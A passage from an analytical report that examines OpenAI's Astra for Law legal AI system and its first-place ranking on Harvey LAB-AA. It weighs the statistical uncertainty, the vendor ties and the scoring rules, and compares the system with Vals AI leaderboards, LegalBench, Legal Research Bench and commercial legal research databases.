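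| 16 | 9 | 2 | 6.5% |
| 13 | 12 | 5 | 14% |
| 8 | 17 | 10 | 25% |

The difference would be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level only if the general model passed no more than one task that Astra for Law failed. Artificial Analysis has the results needed to check this, and could publish them by task number without revealing the private tasks.

Running each task several times would also make the scores more reliable, because a model can produce a different document each time and one missing sentence can make it fail. Artificial Analysis runs each Harvey LAB-AA task once, but it runs each task three times in APEX-Agents-AA, another test of professional work, and five times in GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long documents. Variation between runs may explain why GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower at extra-high effort than at high effort.

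Repeating the tasks doesn't make up for having so few of them, though. If the true rates were 20.8% and 15.0%, an unpaired statistical test would need about 675 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Harvey's public set is large enough, but developers can train on it.

### Rankings within a practice area

A tax department might care more about the five tax tasks than about the other 115, but five tasks are too few to conclude much from. If a system passes one of the five, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%.

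If Astra for Law had the same 20.8% chance of passing every task, it would still fail all five tasks in an average of seven or eight of the 24 areas. These results could look like weaknesses in particular fields of law, though they would be due to chance. If GPT-6.2 Astra, the general model, likewise had a 15.0% chance on every task, and the results were independent, Astra for Law would finish ahead in about ten areas, level in eight and behind in six. Astra for Law could therefore finish behind in six areas even if it were better in all 24.

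Artificial Analysis charts its results by area of law and colours each area separately, from red for the lowest score to green for the highest. Green therefore marks the highest-scoring model on the chart, which may have passed only one or two of the five tasks. The same green can stand for quite different scores in tax and in litigation.

Harvey's first public release had about 1,250 tasks, or roughly 52 per area if they were evenly divided. At a pass rate of 20%, 52 tasks would narrow the interval to about 11 points either side. That is still wide, but a department could tell whether a system fails nearly every task in the department's field.

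### The choice of rivals and the legal search index

The other 14 entries in the top 15 are all general models. Harvey Tenet and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal are not among them. First place therefore puts Astra for Law ahead of the models that a legal product might run on, but does not show how it compares with most of the legal products that a firm would consider instead.

A rival product might gain as much as OpenAI has by adding its own instructions, tools and sources to one of those general models. Vendors would normally also supply the kind of document tools that Artificial Analysis left out to test "raw model ability".

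Astra for Law may also have had access to its legal search index, a resource that its rivals lacked. The offline sandbox does not rule this out, because it restricts what the system's code can reach, while the model runs on OpenAI's servers. A search made there would not have to pass through the sandbox.

Most of the answers in a Harvey task are in the folder, but an index could help with a criterion about how a court reads an anti-assignment clause or about a statutory filing deadline. A few such criteria could matter, because the gap between Astra for Law and GPT-6.2 Astra is about 40 criteria.

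An advantage from the index would be legitimate for a buyer, because customers get the index too. It would give less support to OpenAI's headline that Astra for Law "leads in legal intelligence", which suggests better reasoning. Artificial Analysis could separate the effect of the index from that of reasoning by running the system again with the index switched off.

OpenAI announced the ranking on the day it released the update, so Artificial Analysis must have tested the system earlier, presumably with OpenAI's help, but the leaderboard gives no details of the arrangement. The firm probably used a programming interface, because it lists a cost per task for Astra for Law, which it calculates from the amount of text a system reads and writes. Most customers will use the product in ChatGPT, with a different harness and perhaps different limits on how long it can work, so their results may be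 better or worse than the score.

Early access also lets a developer see how a new version scored before deciding whether to publicize the result, as OpenAI could here. This helps explain why such announcements so often report a first place, though it does not make the score wrong.

### Harvey's ties to OpenAI

OpenAI has backed Harvey almost from the beginning. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, Harvey's founders used GPT-3 to answer 100 questions about landlord and tenant law, and three lawyers judged 86 of the answers fit to send to a client without edits. The founders emailed these results to OpenAI's general counsel in 2022 and met OpenAI's leadership that July. In November, the OpenAI Startup Fund led Harvey's first funding round, of $5 million.

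Harvey also named OpenAI as a backer in April 2023 and in December 2023, when it raised $80 million. These three rounds raised $106 million, only part of it from OpenAI, out of the $806 million Harvey had raised by July 2025. OpenAI therefore has a financial interest in Harvey, though later investors have put in far more.

OpenAI also helped Harvey build a custom model for questions about case law. Harvey offered only OpenAI's models until May 2025, when it announced that it would add models from Anthropic and Google. It still builds on OpenAI's newest models. In OpenAI's customer story *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (23 September 2026), Harvey reports substantial improvements in formatting and awareness of context.

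OpenAI's launch material includes an endorsement from Niko Grupen, who helped create the benchmark. Grupen, Harvey's head of applied research and the first author of its article introducing Harvey LAB, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and called it "a significant quality improvement over GPT‑5.6 Sol across complex legal tasks". The praise may well be deserved, but it is not a disinterested opinion of OpenAI's legal work.

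The ties could have affected the ranking through the tasks, the scoring rules or the marking. There is little sign of a problem with the tasks. Harvey published the benchmark in May, months before GPT-6 Astra came out, and no OpenAI model was among the five leaders that Artificial Analysis named in July. Harvey also has reasons to want a fair test, since it sells products that run on several companies' models and has its own model, Harvey Tenet.

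The scoring rules deserve more scrutiny because the hallucination check, which Artificial Analysis developed with Harvey, heavily favours OpenAI. The eight OpenAI entries in the top 15 average between 0.03 and 0.09 material hallucinations per task, while every other entry has at least 0.36. But the check has an obvious justification in legal practice, and it did not immediately put OpenAI in front. GPT-6 Astra scored 8.6% despite having only 0.03 material hallucinations per task, and Grok 4.7 took first place in October.

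Developers can train on the public tasks, which have the same design as the 120 private ones. The gains Harvey reports for Tenet suggest that this training would raise scores. Those gains might reflect real legal skill, familiarity with how Harvey writes rubrics, or both. But every developer can use the public tasks, so they give OpenAI no special advantage.

Favouritism is unlikely to explain the lead, because the marking panel comes from three companies. Astra for Law has 21 more passing verdicts than GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Sol gives only one verdict per task, so to create that gap alone it would have had to wrongly pass Astra for Law's work on 21 tasks without doing the same for GPT-6.2 Astra.

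The hallucination check, which relies on GPT-6 Sol, is more vulnerable to error, but only a large error would overturn the result. If Astra for Law earned its 25 tasks' worth of credit from 25 fully passing documents, GPT-6 Sol would have had to miss a material hallucination in ten of them for the system to fall below Meta's Muse Wonder Full, the best model from another company. Fewer misses would be enough if GPT-6 Sol had also been too strict with Meta's work. Lawyers could check for missed hallucinations by reading only the 25 to 75 documents that earned Astra for Law any credit.

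## How Astra for Law compares on other legal tests

Other legal tests offer mostly indirect evidence about Astra for Law. Vals AI runs its own version of Harvey LAB but lists only the general model, GPT-6.2 Astra. No Astra model is among the leaders on LegalBench, an older test of short legal questions. Astra for Law was tested on LAB: USCL, which covers brief writing, but OpenAI says only that it was "a top performer."

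Results for the general model are still worth checking, because Astra for Law runs on it. Scores from two tests are seldom comparable, so it is safer to compare ranks. A reader can take the models that appear in both tests, rank them in each, and check whether a difference in the tests' rules explains any large change in rank.

### LAB: USCL and brief writing

Harvey developed LAB: USCL with Grubel. "USCL" may stand for "US civil litigation", which would fit the subject, but that is a guess.

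LAB: USCL appears from its name to be related to Harvey LAB. Harvey also has LAB: Contracts, LAB: Firm Knowledge and LAB Diligence, each with its own tasks, so a high rank on one does not imply a high rank on another. Every LAB: Contracts score that Harvey reports comes from Harvey's own runs. A buyer should therefore ask OpenAI who ran LAB: USCL, how many tasks it has and where Astra for Law ranked.

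The marking method matters more for briefs than for most legal documents. Court results are a poor guide to a brief's quality because the facts or the law can decide a case however good the brief is. The main alternatives are a rubric and a direct comparison between two briefs, and they can produce different winners. Lawyers can use a rubric to check whether a brief cites the controlling case and answers the other side's best argument, but it is less useful for judging which brief is more persuasive. Lawyers who compare two briefs directly can judge that, though they may prefer the better-written one without noticing that it misstates a case.

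Access to sources could also affect the result. A brief depends on legal authority, so the legal search index should help Astra for Law more with a brief than with a folder of contracts. A litigator who already has a research database may want to ask whether the rival systems could look up sources too.

### Vals AI's version of Harvey LAB

Vals AI updated its HLAB-Vals-1.1 leaderboard on 19 November 2026, two days after OpenAI released the new Astra for Law. The leaderboard ranks 44 models on Harvey's 120 private tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.08%, followed by Meta's Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open, both at 25.00%. GPT-6.2 Astra is twelfth, at 16.25%.

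This leaderboard's score is an all-pass rate, but it omits the hallucination check that Harvey LAB-AA includes. Leaving out the check appears to change the order of the models considerably. Nine models are both on this leaderboard and in the top 15 on Harvey LAB-AA, and the table ranks them against each other.

| Model | Place among the nine, Harvey LAB-AA | Place among the nine, Vals AI | Material hallucinations per task, Harvey LAB-AA |
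|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 | 5 | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3 | 6 | 0.05 |
| Muse Wonder | 4 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.7 | 5 (tied) | 4 | 0.74 |
| Qwen4 Max | 5 (tied) | 3 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 7 | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 9 | 0.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 9 | 8 | 0.09 |

OpenAI's two best general models rank behind Muse Wonder, Grok 4.7 and Qwen4 Max, all of which make many more material hallucinations. We would expect this if OpenAI leads on Harvey LAB-AA because of the hallucination rule.

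The scores support the same conclusion. The rough estimate of Harvey LAB-AA scores without the rule gave 24% for both Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which have 23.75% and 23.33% on Vals AI's leaderboard. It gave 20% for Grok 4.7, which has 18.33%, and 16% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has 16.25%. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the same estimate gave 15% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Vals AI measured 5.00%.

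Vals AI's test also gives models more help than Harvey LAB-AA does. It keeps the ready-made skills in Harvey's harness and adds other help, such as prompting a model to continue if it stops without formally finishing. Models that handle files clumsily could therefore do better on Vals AI's test.

The two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are also older. If they favour their own developers' models, the effect is too small to put either company first. No OpenAI model is in the top eleven, and the highest-ranked Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, is 28th.

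The leaderboard has the same number of tasks as Harvey LAB-AA, so it is just as uncertain. Gemini 4 Argon leads second place by two and a half tasks, a gap that could easily be due to chance. It leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 13 tasks, which is just past the usual threshold for significance (z of about 2.1 in an unpaired test). That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Gemini 4 Argon was picked for having the top score out of 44 models.

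#### Where Astra for Law might rank

On Harvey LAB-AA, Astra for Law scores 5.8 points more than the general model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The same gain on Vals AI's leaderboard would take it to about 22%, in sixth place. With no gain it would tie the general model for twelfth, and with a ten-point gain it would be second. The uncertainty in the measured gain is wide enough to include all of these outcomes, so the leaderboard neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's first place. But it casts doubt on whether Astra for Law would come first without a penalty for hallucinations.

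Gemini 4 Argon is missing from the top 15 on Harvey LAB-AA. Artificial Analysis may not have tested it, or the model may have lost credit for hallucinations or for some other reason. A firm choosing between Google and OpenAI should find out which, because Gemini 4 Argon is the stronger of the two general models on the rubric alone, meeting 96.3% of the criteria on Vals AI's version against 94.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

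#### Results by practice area

Vals AI also averages results by practice area across all the models it tested. The highest rates of fully passed tasks are 30.5% in energy and natural resources and 22.5% in data privacy and cybersecurity. But models meet the largest share of criteria, 94.8% on average, in intellectual property and in corporate mergers and acquisitions. A higher criterion pass rate in a field therefore does not necessarily mean more complete documents for a lawyer.

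Averaging over 44 models removes much of the chance variation in any one model's results, but the average still depends on which tasks Harvey wrote. In an area with five tasks, a single task that every model passed would raise the average by up to 20 points. The energy result may reflect one or two easy tasks rather than anything about energy law.

### Harvey's further-trained models

In November 2026, Harvey reported that Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model that anyone can download and adapt, had passed 30.3% of Legal Agent Benchmark tasks after Harvey trained it further. That score is higher than any on Vals AI's leaderboard, where the model has 25.00% without Harvey's training.

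Harvey has described this kind of training in detail for another model, Harvey Tenet, which it developed from the Chinese model Kimi K3. Harvey may have trained Muse Spark Open similarly.

#### How Harvey trained Tenet

Harvey used about 1,750 practice tasks with the same structure as those in Harvey LAB, and says it used no customer data. It trained the model by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at each task and adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

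Kimi K3 attempted each task eight times. A judge model, Kimi 2.6, marked each attempt against the rubric, and Harvey turned the marks into a reward with three main parts:

**Reward = *a* × share of criteria met + *b* × number of legal issues solved + bonus if every criterion is met**

Here *a* and *b* are weights. The first part gives credit for partial progress, which the all-pass rate does not. Without that credit, the model would learn little from a difficult task, because nearly every attempt would score zero. The bonus encourages the model to produce the perfect documents that count towards the benchmark score.

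The training software compared each attempt with the other seven at the same task. It then made the model more likely to repeat the approaches used in the better attempts and less likely to repeat those used in the worse ones. This corrects for difficulty, since an attempt that meets 80% of the criteria may be excellent on one task and poor on another. Harvey also gave a small advantage to shorter documents, so the model could not gain just by writing more.

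Training took about two months on roughly 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips. A well-funded software company could afford that, but most law firms could not.

The reward does not separately penalize false statements that no criterion covers. Harvey reports improvements in citations, which may help reduce such statements. A hallucination count from the Harvey LAB-AA check would show whether the additional coverage came with more errors.

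#### What the training achieved

Harvey says Tenet passed almost twice as many held-out Harvey LAB tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points. This implies that Kimi K3 passed around 10% of the 120 tasks and Tenet a little under 20%, a difference of about 11 tasks. Tenet ranked second on the benchmark when Harvey published the result.

The gain on LAB: Contracts is much less convincing. Harvey describes it as 20% more tasks, or two percentage points. That test has 50 held-out tasks, so two points equals one task. Harvey also claims first place there, but it ran all the models itself.

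Some of the improvement may come from the harness. Harvey also tested Tenet on the corporate-law part of APEX Agents, Mercor's test of long professional assignments. It ran Tenet in its own harness but used Mercor's published scores for the other models. When Harvey ran untrained Kimi K3 in the new harness, its score rose from 58.8% to 67.5%. Comparing Tenet with the published Kimi K3 score would therefore overstate the effect of training by 8.7 points. The harness improved Claude Fable 5's score by 7.7% but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2%.

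Training had little effect on legal knowledge. On the hard questions in PRBench, a test of professional reasoning from the company Scale AI, Tenet met 36.8% of the criteria and Kimi K3 met 36.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Training seems instead to have made Tenet better at working through a folder and writing up the results.

#### Why 30.3% cannot be compared with 20.8%

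Harvey's version of Muse Spark Open scores 9.5 points higher than Astra for Law, but the gap may reflect a difference between the tests rather than the models. Muse Wonder Full scores 13.1% on Harvey LAB-AA and 23.33% on Vals AI's version, a difference of 10.2 points, even though both use Harvey's private tasks.

Harvey attributes differences between its scores and outside testers' scores to the harness and the judges. The hallucination rule could affect the trained model's score even more. If the model made material hallucinations at the same rate as Astra for Law, and they occurred at random, the rule would lower its score only from 30.3% to about 29%. At the rate of Muse Spark 1.3, another Meta model, the score would fall to less than 6%. The trained model could therefore finish well ahead of Astra for Law on Harvey LAB-AA or well behind it.

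Vals AI's 25.00% for the untrained model is a closer comparison, because Harvey considers Vals AI's method nearer to its own. But Harvey must have used a different number of tasks, judges or runs than Vals AI, because two judges marking 120 tasks once can produce 30.0% or 30.4%, but not Harvey's 30.3%. If Harvey used about 120 tasks, the gain of 5.3 points equals about six tasks and could be due to chance.

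The result still matters to a buyer because it suggests that a legal software company can start from a free model and match the best general models on this kind of work, at least when hallucinations aren't counted. Artificial Analysis could compare Harvey's model and Astra for Law directly by running both under the same rules.

### LegalBench and short legal questions

LegalBench is a much older kind of test. *LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a collaborative project. Its 40 authors came mainly from universities, including Stanford and Chicago, so it does not have Harvey LAB's close ties to a legal AI vendor.

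The test has 162 tasks covering six types of legal reasoning, with more than 200,000 examples in all. Each task is a set of similar short questions. In one, the model classifies trademarks, for instance as "fanciful", the legal term for an invented word. The standard marking software compares the model's answer with the correct one letter by letter. Harvey points out that a modern chat model may give the right answer but fail because it replies "the mark is fanciful". Testers can avoid this by making the model answer in a fixed format.

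Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard, last updated on 1 October 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%, Claude Fable 5.1 second with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon third with 88.30%. The highest-ranked OpenAI model is GPT-5.6 Sol, in ninth place with 86.97%. Neither Astra for Law nor GPT-6 Astra is in the top 38, and the update predates the November models.

A buyer can learn little from the absence, because LegalBench no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. First place and 38th are only 4.5 points apart. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 scores 84.32%, nearly the same as Grok 4.7 at 84.39%, even though Grok 4.7 took first place on Harvey LAB-AA in October 2026.

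A high rank on LegalBench also says little about performance on full assignments. Five models in its top 38 are on Vals AI's Harvey LAB leaderboard as well:

| Model | LegalBench | Vals AI's version of Harvey LAB |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30% | 27.08% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.99% | 12.08% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.21% | 12.92% |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.84% | 14.58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.39% | 18.33% |

Gemini 4 Argon leads on both tests, but the other four models finish in the opposite order. This shows that a buyer cannot use one test to predict the other, though five models are too few to suggest that a good LegalBench score is a bad sign.

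#### Why 90% and 20% are compatible

Most of the gap comes from what counts as a success. A LegalBench score is the share of short questions that a model answers correctly, while the all-pass rate is the share of long documents that meet every criterion. If a model had an independent 88.56% chance of meeting each of 55 criteria, it would produce a document that met them all about once in 800 attempts (0.8856^55 = 0.00125).

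The criterion pass rate is therefore the closer equivalent to a LegalBench score. Astra for Law meets 94.4% of the criteria on Harvey LAB-AA. Many of those criteria check simple facts, whereas LegalBench marks only the final answer to each question, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the full assignments are easier.

LegalBench and Harvey LAB also test different skills. A LegalBench question specifies what the model must decide and usually includes the text it needs, whereas Grupen and colleagues designed Harvey LAB so that the model has to find the text itself. A model might correctly classify every change-of-control clause it is shown, yet miss one in an appendix it never opened.

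The amount of material can matter even more than the kind of question. In Harvey's LAB Diligence test, one task can involve up to 80 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), or very roughly 60 million English words. None of the general models and coding agents that Harvey first tried met more than 43.8% of the criteria. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached 46.1% with a harness that let a main agent assign parts of the data room to other agents. Further training raised this to 60.1%, largely because the model learned to delegate more of the reading. Astra for Law may therefore not meet 94% of the criteria on very large data rooms.

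## How Astra for Law finds legal sources and how often it answers correctly

The folder in a Harvey LAB task holds most of what the system needs. In legal research, the system starts with only the client's facts and has to find the law itself. Models do this badly from memory. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 US legal questions, with and without search tools. Without the tools, the share of fully correct answers fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 13, fell from 42.9% with tools to 8.7% without them.

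### A research question from facts to answer

A public sample question in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) concerns a Virginia trucking company that chose two refrigerated trailers from a national manufacturer. A finance company bought the trailers for $85,000 each and leased them to the trucking company for 60 months at $2,200 a month per trailer, or $264,000 in all. Before signing, the trucking company received a copy of the purchase agreement, which included the manufacturer's two-year warranty.

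The compressors failed four months after delivery. The manufacturer agreed to repair them but went into liquidation, and the bankruptcy trustee refused to honour the warranty. The lease makes the payments "absolute and unconditional". The haulier has stopped paying. Is it allowed to, and is the finance company responsible for the defects?

Any research agent has to take much the same steps to answer this question, and the legal search index in Astra for Law helps mainly with the searching and reading. Before that, the system must identify the type of transaction. The term "finance lease" never appears in the question, but the answer depends on that category. Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that states enact with their own changes, has special rules for finance leases. This lease qualifies because the haulier chose the trailers, the finance company bought them in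 order to lease them out, and the haulier saw the purchase agreement before signing the lease. A system that treats the deal as an ordinary sale will research the wrong rules, however good its database is.

It then needs search terms. A keyword search looks for exact words, so "hell or high water", the lawyers' name for a clause that requires payment whatever happens, should find useful cases, while "broken trailer" probably won't. CourtListener, the free case-law database that Astra for Law draws on, also offers semantic search, which looks beyond exact matches to the meaning of a query (Gao, 2025, *Semantic Search API Now Live!*). This lets the system search with a question in ordinary language, such as whether a lessee must keep paying for defective equipment. But the search may return cases that sound similar and apply different law, such as disputes over rent withheld for a damp flat.

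The searches should produce a shortlist of authorities, here mainly sections of the Virginia Code: § 8.2A-103 defines a finance lease, § 8.2A-407 covers the duty to pay, and § 8.2A-209 extends the manufacturer's warranty to the lessee. A system can miss authorities if it searches too few sources. Drozdov and colleagues report that Grok 4.3 relied on web search for this question and never queried CourtListener. It cited three authorities and earned 76% of the rubric's weighted points.

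The search has to return the conditions in a section as well as its main rule, because the answer can depend on them. Under § 8.2A-407, the lessee's promises become "irrevocable and independent" once it accepts the goods, provided the lease is not a consumer lease. A haulier that had properly rejected the trailers on delivery would be in a different position. If the search returned an excerpt without those conditions, the system could still reach the right conclusion for this client but get it wrong for one that had rejected the goods or signed a consumer lease.

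The system must also decide which authorities bind the court. Assuming Virginia law governs the lease, a Virginia court has to follow the Virginia statute but not *C & J Vantage Leasing Co. v. Wolfe*, a 2011 Iowa decision cited in a sample answer on the Vals AI site. The answer reasonably uses the case as an example of how courts elsewhere read the same uniform provisions. Presenting it as settling the point in Virginia would be a mistake, as would citing it without checking that it is still good law.

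The answer to both questions is no. The haulier must keep paying the finance company and pursue its warranty claim in the manufacturer's bankruptcy. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion after 174 tool calls, 117 of them web searches, but got no credit because it cited no authority. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities and missed one criterion. The sample answer also lists eight sources, so it is probably Claude Opus 4.8's. It reads like a thorough memo, and a lawyer who didn't already know this area could easily overlook the omission.

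### What the legal search index contains

The index of US cases, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions covers more than 230 million web addresses, and Riley reports that it gains new sources daily. The number of addresses is a poor measure of coverage, because a state code can span thousands of pages and the same opinion can appear at several addresses.

The case law comes from CourtListener, which OpenAI says contains more than 99.9% of published US precedential cases, meaning decisions that later courts may have to follow. The trailer question depends mainly on a statute, so the index's collection of state codes would matter more for it than CourtListener.

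The non-profit Free Law Project runs CourtListener and built its collection over many years. LLRX's *Is Better Case Law Data Fueling a Legal Research Boom?* reports that, as of 2024, Harvard's law library had scanned the printed reports of older cases, but its collection stopped in 2020 and left out opinions that courts first issued in digital form. CourtListener mostly filled that gap with a "quite complete" set of recent state and federal appellate opinions.

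*Grounded Legal Research in ChatGPT* (Dahlberg, 2026), Free Law Project's own account of its arrangement with OpenAI, announced a plugin that connects ChatGPT users directly to CourtListener. The announcement came on the day Astra for Law launched. The plugin gives users case law, federal court filings, transcripts of oral arguments, alerts about new developments and records of which cases cite which. Each result links to the underlying document. Michael Lissner, the group's executive director, presented the plugin as a way to bring good legal research tools to everyone.

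Dahlberg mentions neither OpenAI's index nor the 99.9% figure. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could keep CourtListener's cases in its own index and also let users query the live database. Free Law Project lists OpenAI among the organisations it works with. The difference matters to lawyers because the plugin gives them access to court filings and citation records that the index may not contain.

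OpenAI has no exclusive right to this material. CourtListener became available in Anthropic's Claude in May 2026 (O'Diah, 2026, *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*). In August, *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (Whiston, 2026) announced a similar connection for Google's legal product. Firms that use either rival can search the same cases, so any advantage for Astra for Law has to come from the other sources in its index, how it searches them, or its legal instructions.

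### What is missing or uncertain

OpenAI's 99.9% figure is hard to check. Free Law Project's *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025) describes plans to scan more cases in 2026 and provide an "unimpeachable" case law database, which suggests that the group still saw room for improvement. On its home page, the group also says it hopes to host a comprehensive collection of American case law soon. Neither statement contradicts OpenAI's figure, since "comprehensive" could include decisions that the figure leaves out. But even 0.1% of a collection of several million cases is several thousand cases.

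The largest such group is unpublished decisions, which are not binding precedent. Lawyers still cite them to show how judges treat similar facts. CourtListener's archive of federal filings contains some of this material, but it has hundreds of millions of docket entries and only millions of documents, so most entries list a filing without a copy of it. The gap is bigger for state courts, which handle the vast majority of US cases, because CourtListener has mainly their opinions. Hicks (2026) says in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that CourtListener will soon add dockets and filings from courts in five states.

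The announced contents of the index do not include a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision and warns if one has overturned it. Free Law Project planned to launch a free citator in 2026 but was still testing it in November. Hicks therefore recommends a commercial one. The plugin's citation records can show that 40 later cases cite a decision, but someone has to read those cases to find out whether any of them overruled it.

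Harvey built LAB: USCL, a test of brief writing, from CourtListener's cases and federal filings. In part of the test, the models could search CourtListener. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. They also conceded points their client did not need to give up and dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

The announced contents of the index also don't include legal commentary such as treatises and practice guides, though a web search may find some. For example, the sample answer to the trailer question cites the official comment to the Uniform Commercial Code from a Kansas government site. The index has no collection of law from outside the US.

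### What Westlaw and Lexis add

Thomson Reuters' Westlaw and LexisNexis' Lexis are the two main subscription databases for US law. Both contain cases and statutes that anyone can find for free. Subscribers pay largely for what editors have added and for material the publishers own or license.

| Material | Astra for Law's index | Westlaw and Lexis |
|---|---|---|
| Published US cases | More than 99.9%, according to OpenAI | Broad coverage, with editors' summaries of the legal points |
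| Unpublished decisions | Coverage uncertain | Large collections, though not every decision |
| Statutes and regulations | Included | Included, with notes on cases that apply each section |
| Citator | Not among the announced contents | KeyCite on Westlaw, Shepard's on Lexis |
| Treatises and practice guides | Not among the announced contents | Extensive, depending on the subscription |
| Law outside the US | None | Available, depending on the subscription |

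Thomson Reuters argues that a legal AI system needs this material to produce reliable work. The company says the next version of its assistant, CoCounsel Legal, will plan the research, retrieve authoritative content, draft with citations and produce "validated work product", according to LawNext's *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026). LexisNexis makes a similar case for its own AI products, which use Shepard's to check citations.

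The trailer question shows why the argument is plausible. An annotated code would list Virginia decisions under § 8.2A-407, a treatise would explain when a lessee has accepted the goods, and a citator would show whether *C & J Vantage* was still good law. A model with only the statute and a search engine would have to work all this out from the cases.

However, a tool with good content can still give incorrect answers. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The study included tools from both publishers, but it tested 2024 versions, so current rates may be quite different.

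More recent comparisons are scarce. An October 2025 Vals AI study compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions but included none of the market leaders, according to *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The current Legal Research Bench leaderboard lists models rather than subscription products, so buyers can't use it to tell whether Astra for Law answers more questions correctly than CoCounsel Legal or its Lexis equivalent.

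A firm can also use the products together, in some cases through plugins that connect ChatGPT to licensed content. The best reason to keep a subscription is the citator, which shows whether a case has been overturned. An argument that relies on an overturned case can fail, and the index has no announced equivalent to a citator.

### How Legal Research Bench marks an answer

Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed the 413 questions, spending about four attorney-hours on each. The questions cover eight areas of US law. Each question has a rubric that lists only points a correct answer must contain, and the rubrics average 9.4 criteria. As in Harvey LAB, an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion.

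An answer must also pass a source check. One invalid link, or one that does not lead to the authority claimed, makes the whole answer count as wrong. In the paper's main experiment, 4.3% of answers met every criterion but failed this check. Most of the other failures were also substantive, and about 41% of all failed answers missed at least one of the highest-weighted criteria, which include the central legal conclusion.

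High scores are much easier to reach on Legal Research Bench than on Harvey LAB-AA because the rubrics are shorter. A system with an independent 94% chance of meeting each criterion would fully pass about 56% of rubrics with 9.4 criteria, but only 3% of those with 55. A higher score on Legal Research Bench therefore does not mean that Astra for Law is better at research than at long assignments.

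GPT-5.4 marks all the answers. Vals AI has published more evidence about this judge than Artificial Analysis has about its panel. Three attorneys and GPT-5.4 marked the same 341 criteria, and the model agreed with the attorneys' majority 87.4% of the time. The paper compares this with 83.4% for the attorneys, but defines that figure in one place as how often an attorney agreed with the majority and in another as how often two attorneys agreed with each other. If the second definition is right, an individual attorney agreed with the majority about 92% of the time, which would make GPT-5.4 slightly less reliable than a lawyer.

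GPT-5.4 is an OpenAI model, so it might favour OpenAI's systems. Drozdov and colleagues say they found no such leniency, because each judge they tried agreed with the attorneys least often on models from its own developer. This doesn't rule out leniency, since the judges could have graded those models more generously than the attorneys did.

### OpenAI's September test

At launch, OpenAI reported results on 200 of these questions. Astra for Law answered 54.0% correctly, and GPT-6 Astra with web search alone answered 38.7% correctly. Both ran at their highest reasoning effort. Since 38.7% of 200 is not a whole number, OpenAI probably averaged several runs or left out a question.

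The usual calculation for two separate samples gives:

**z = (0.540 − 0.387) ÷ √(0.035² + 0.034²) ≈ 3.1**

If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 500 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 25 percentage points. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for Astra for Law's lead over the general model on Harvey LAB-AA, where z was 1.2.

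Comparing the systems question by question would probably strengthen the result. In the Vals AI paper, models ranked next to each other in the upper part of the ranking gave different results on roughly a quarter of the questions. If Astra for Law and GPT-6 Astra also differed on 50 of the 200 questions, a 15.3-point gap would mean that only Astra for Law was right on about 40 of them and only GPT-6 Astra on about ten. That would raise z to about 4.3.

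The statistics show only that the gap on these questions is unlikely to be luck. OpenAI chose the benchmark, and the 200 questions came from a set that Vals AI licenses to outside companies. A developer with access to that set could adjust a product until it did well on those questions. Vals AI guards against this by basing its own leaderboard on another 208 questions, which it keeps private. There is no evidence that OpenAI tuned Astra for Law this way, but a score on the private set would be more convincing.

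OpenAI also reported two measures of how well the system finds sources. On questions about case law, Astra for Law found 24% more of the reference cases than the general model did. If the general model found 50 of 100, for example, Astra for Law would have found 62. On a separate audited set, it found "up to 54%" more of the relevant passages within the right opinions. "Up to" means this was the best of several comparisons, so the typical gain may have been smaller. This 54% is unrelated to the 54.0% of questions answered correctly.

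The 15-point gain probably comes more from the other sources in the index, a better way of searching it, or the legal instructions than from access to CourtListener's cases. Vals AI lets every model search CourtListener, and under those conditions GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4% on the private questions, almost the same as the 38.7% it scored with web search alone in OpenAI's test. The two tests used different question sets and possibly different effort settings, but Vals AI balanced the sets for difficulty, practice area and question type.

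### The current leaders and the November version

The September result shows that the legal package helped GPT-6 Astra, but not that Astra for Law was better than other companies' models. When Vals AI updated its leaderboard on 5 November 2026, the best general models were already at about the same level as Astra for Law.

| Rank | Model | Fully correct | Questions out of 208 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.77% | 116 |
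| 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 55.29% | 115 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5 | 55.29% | 115 |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.29% | 115 |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Argon | 54.81% | 114 |
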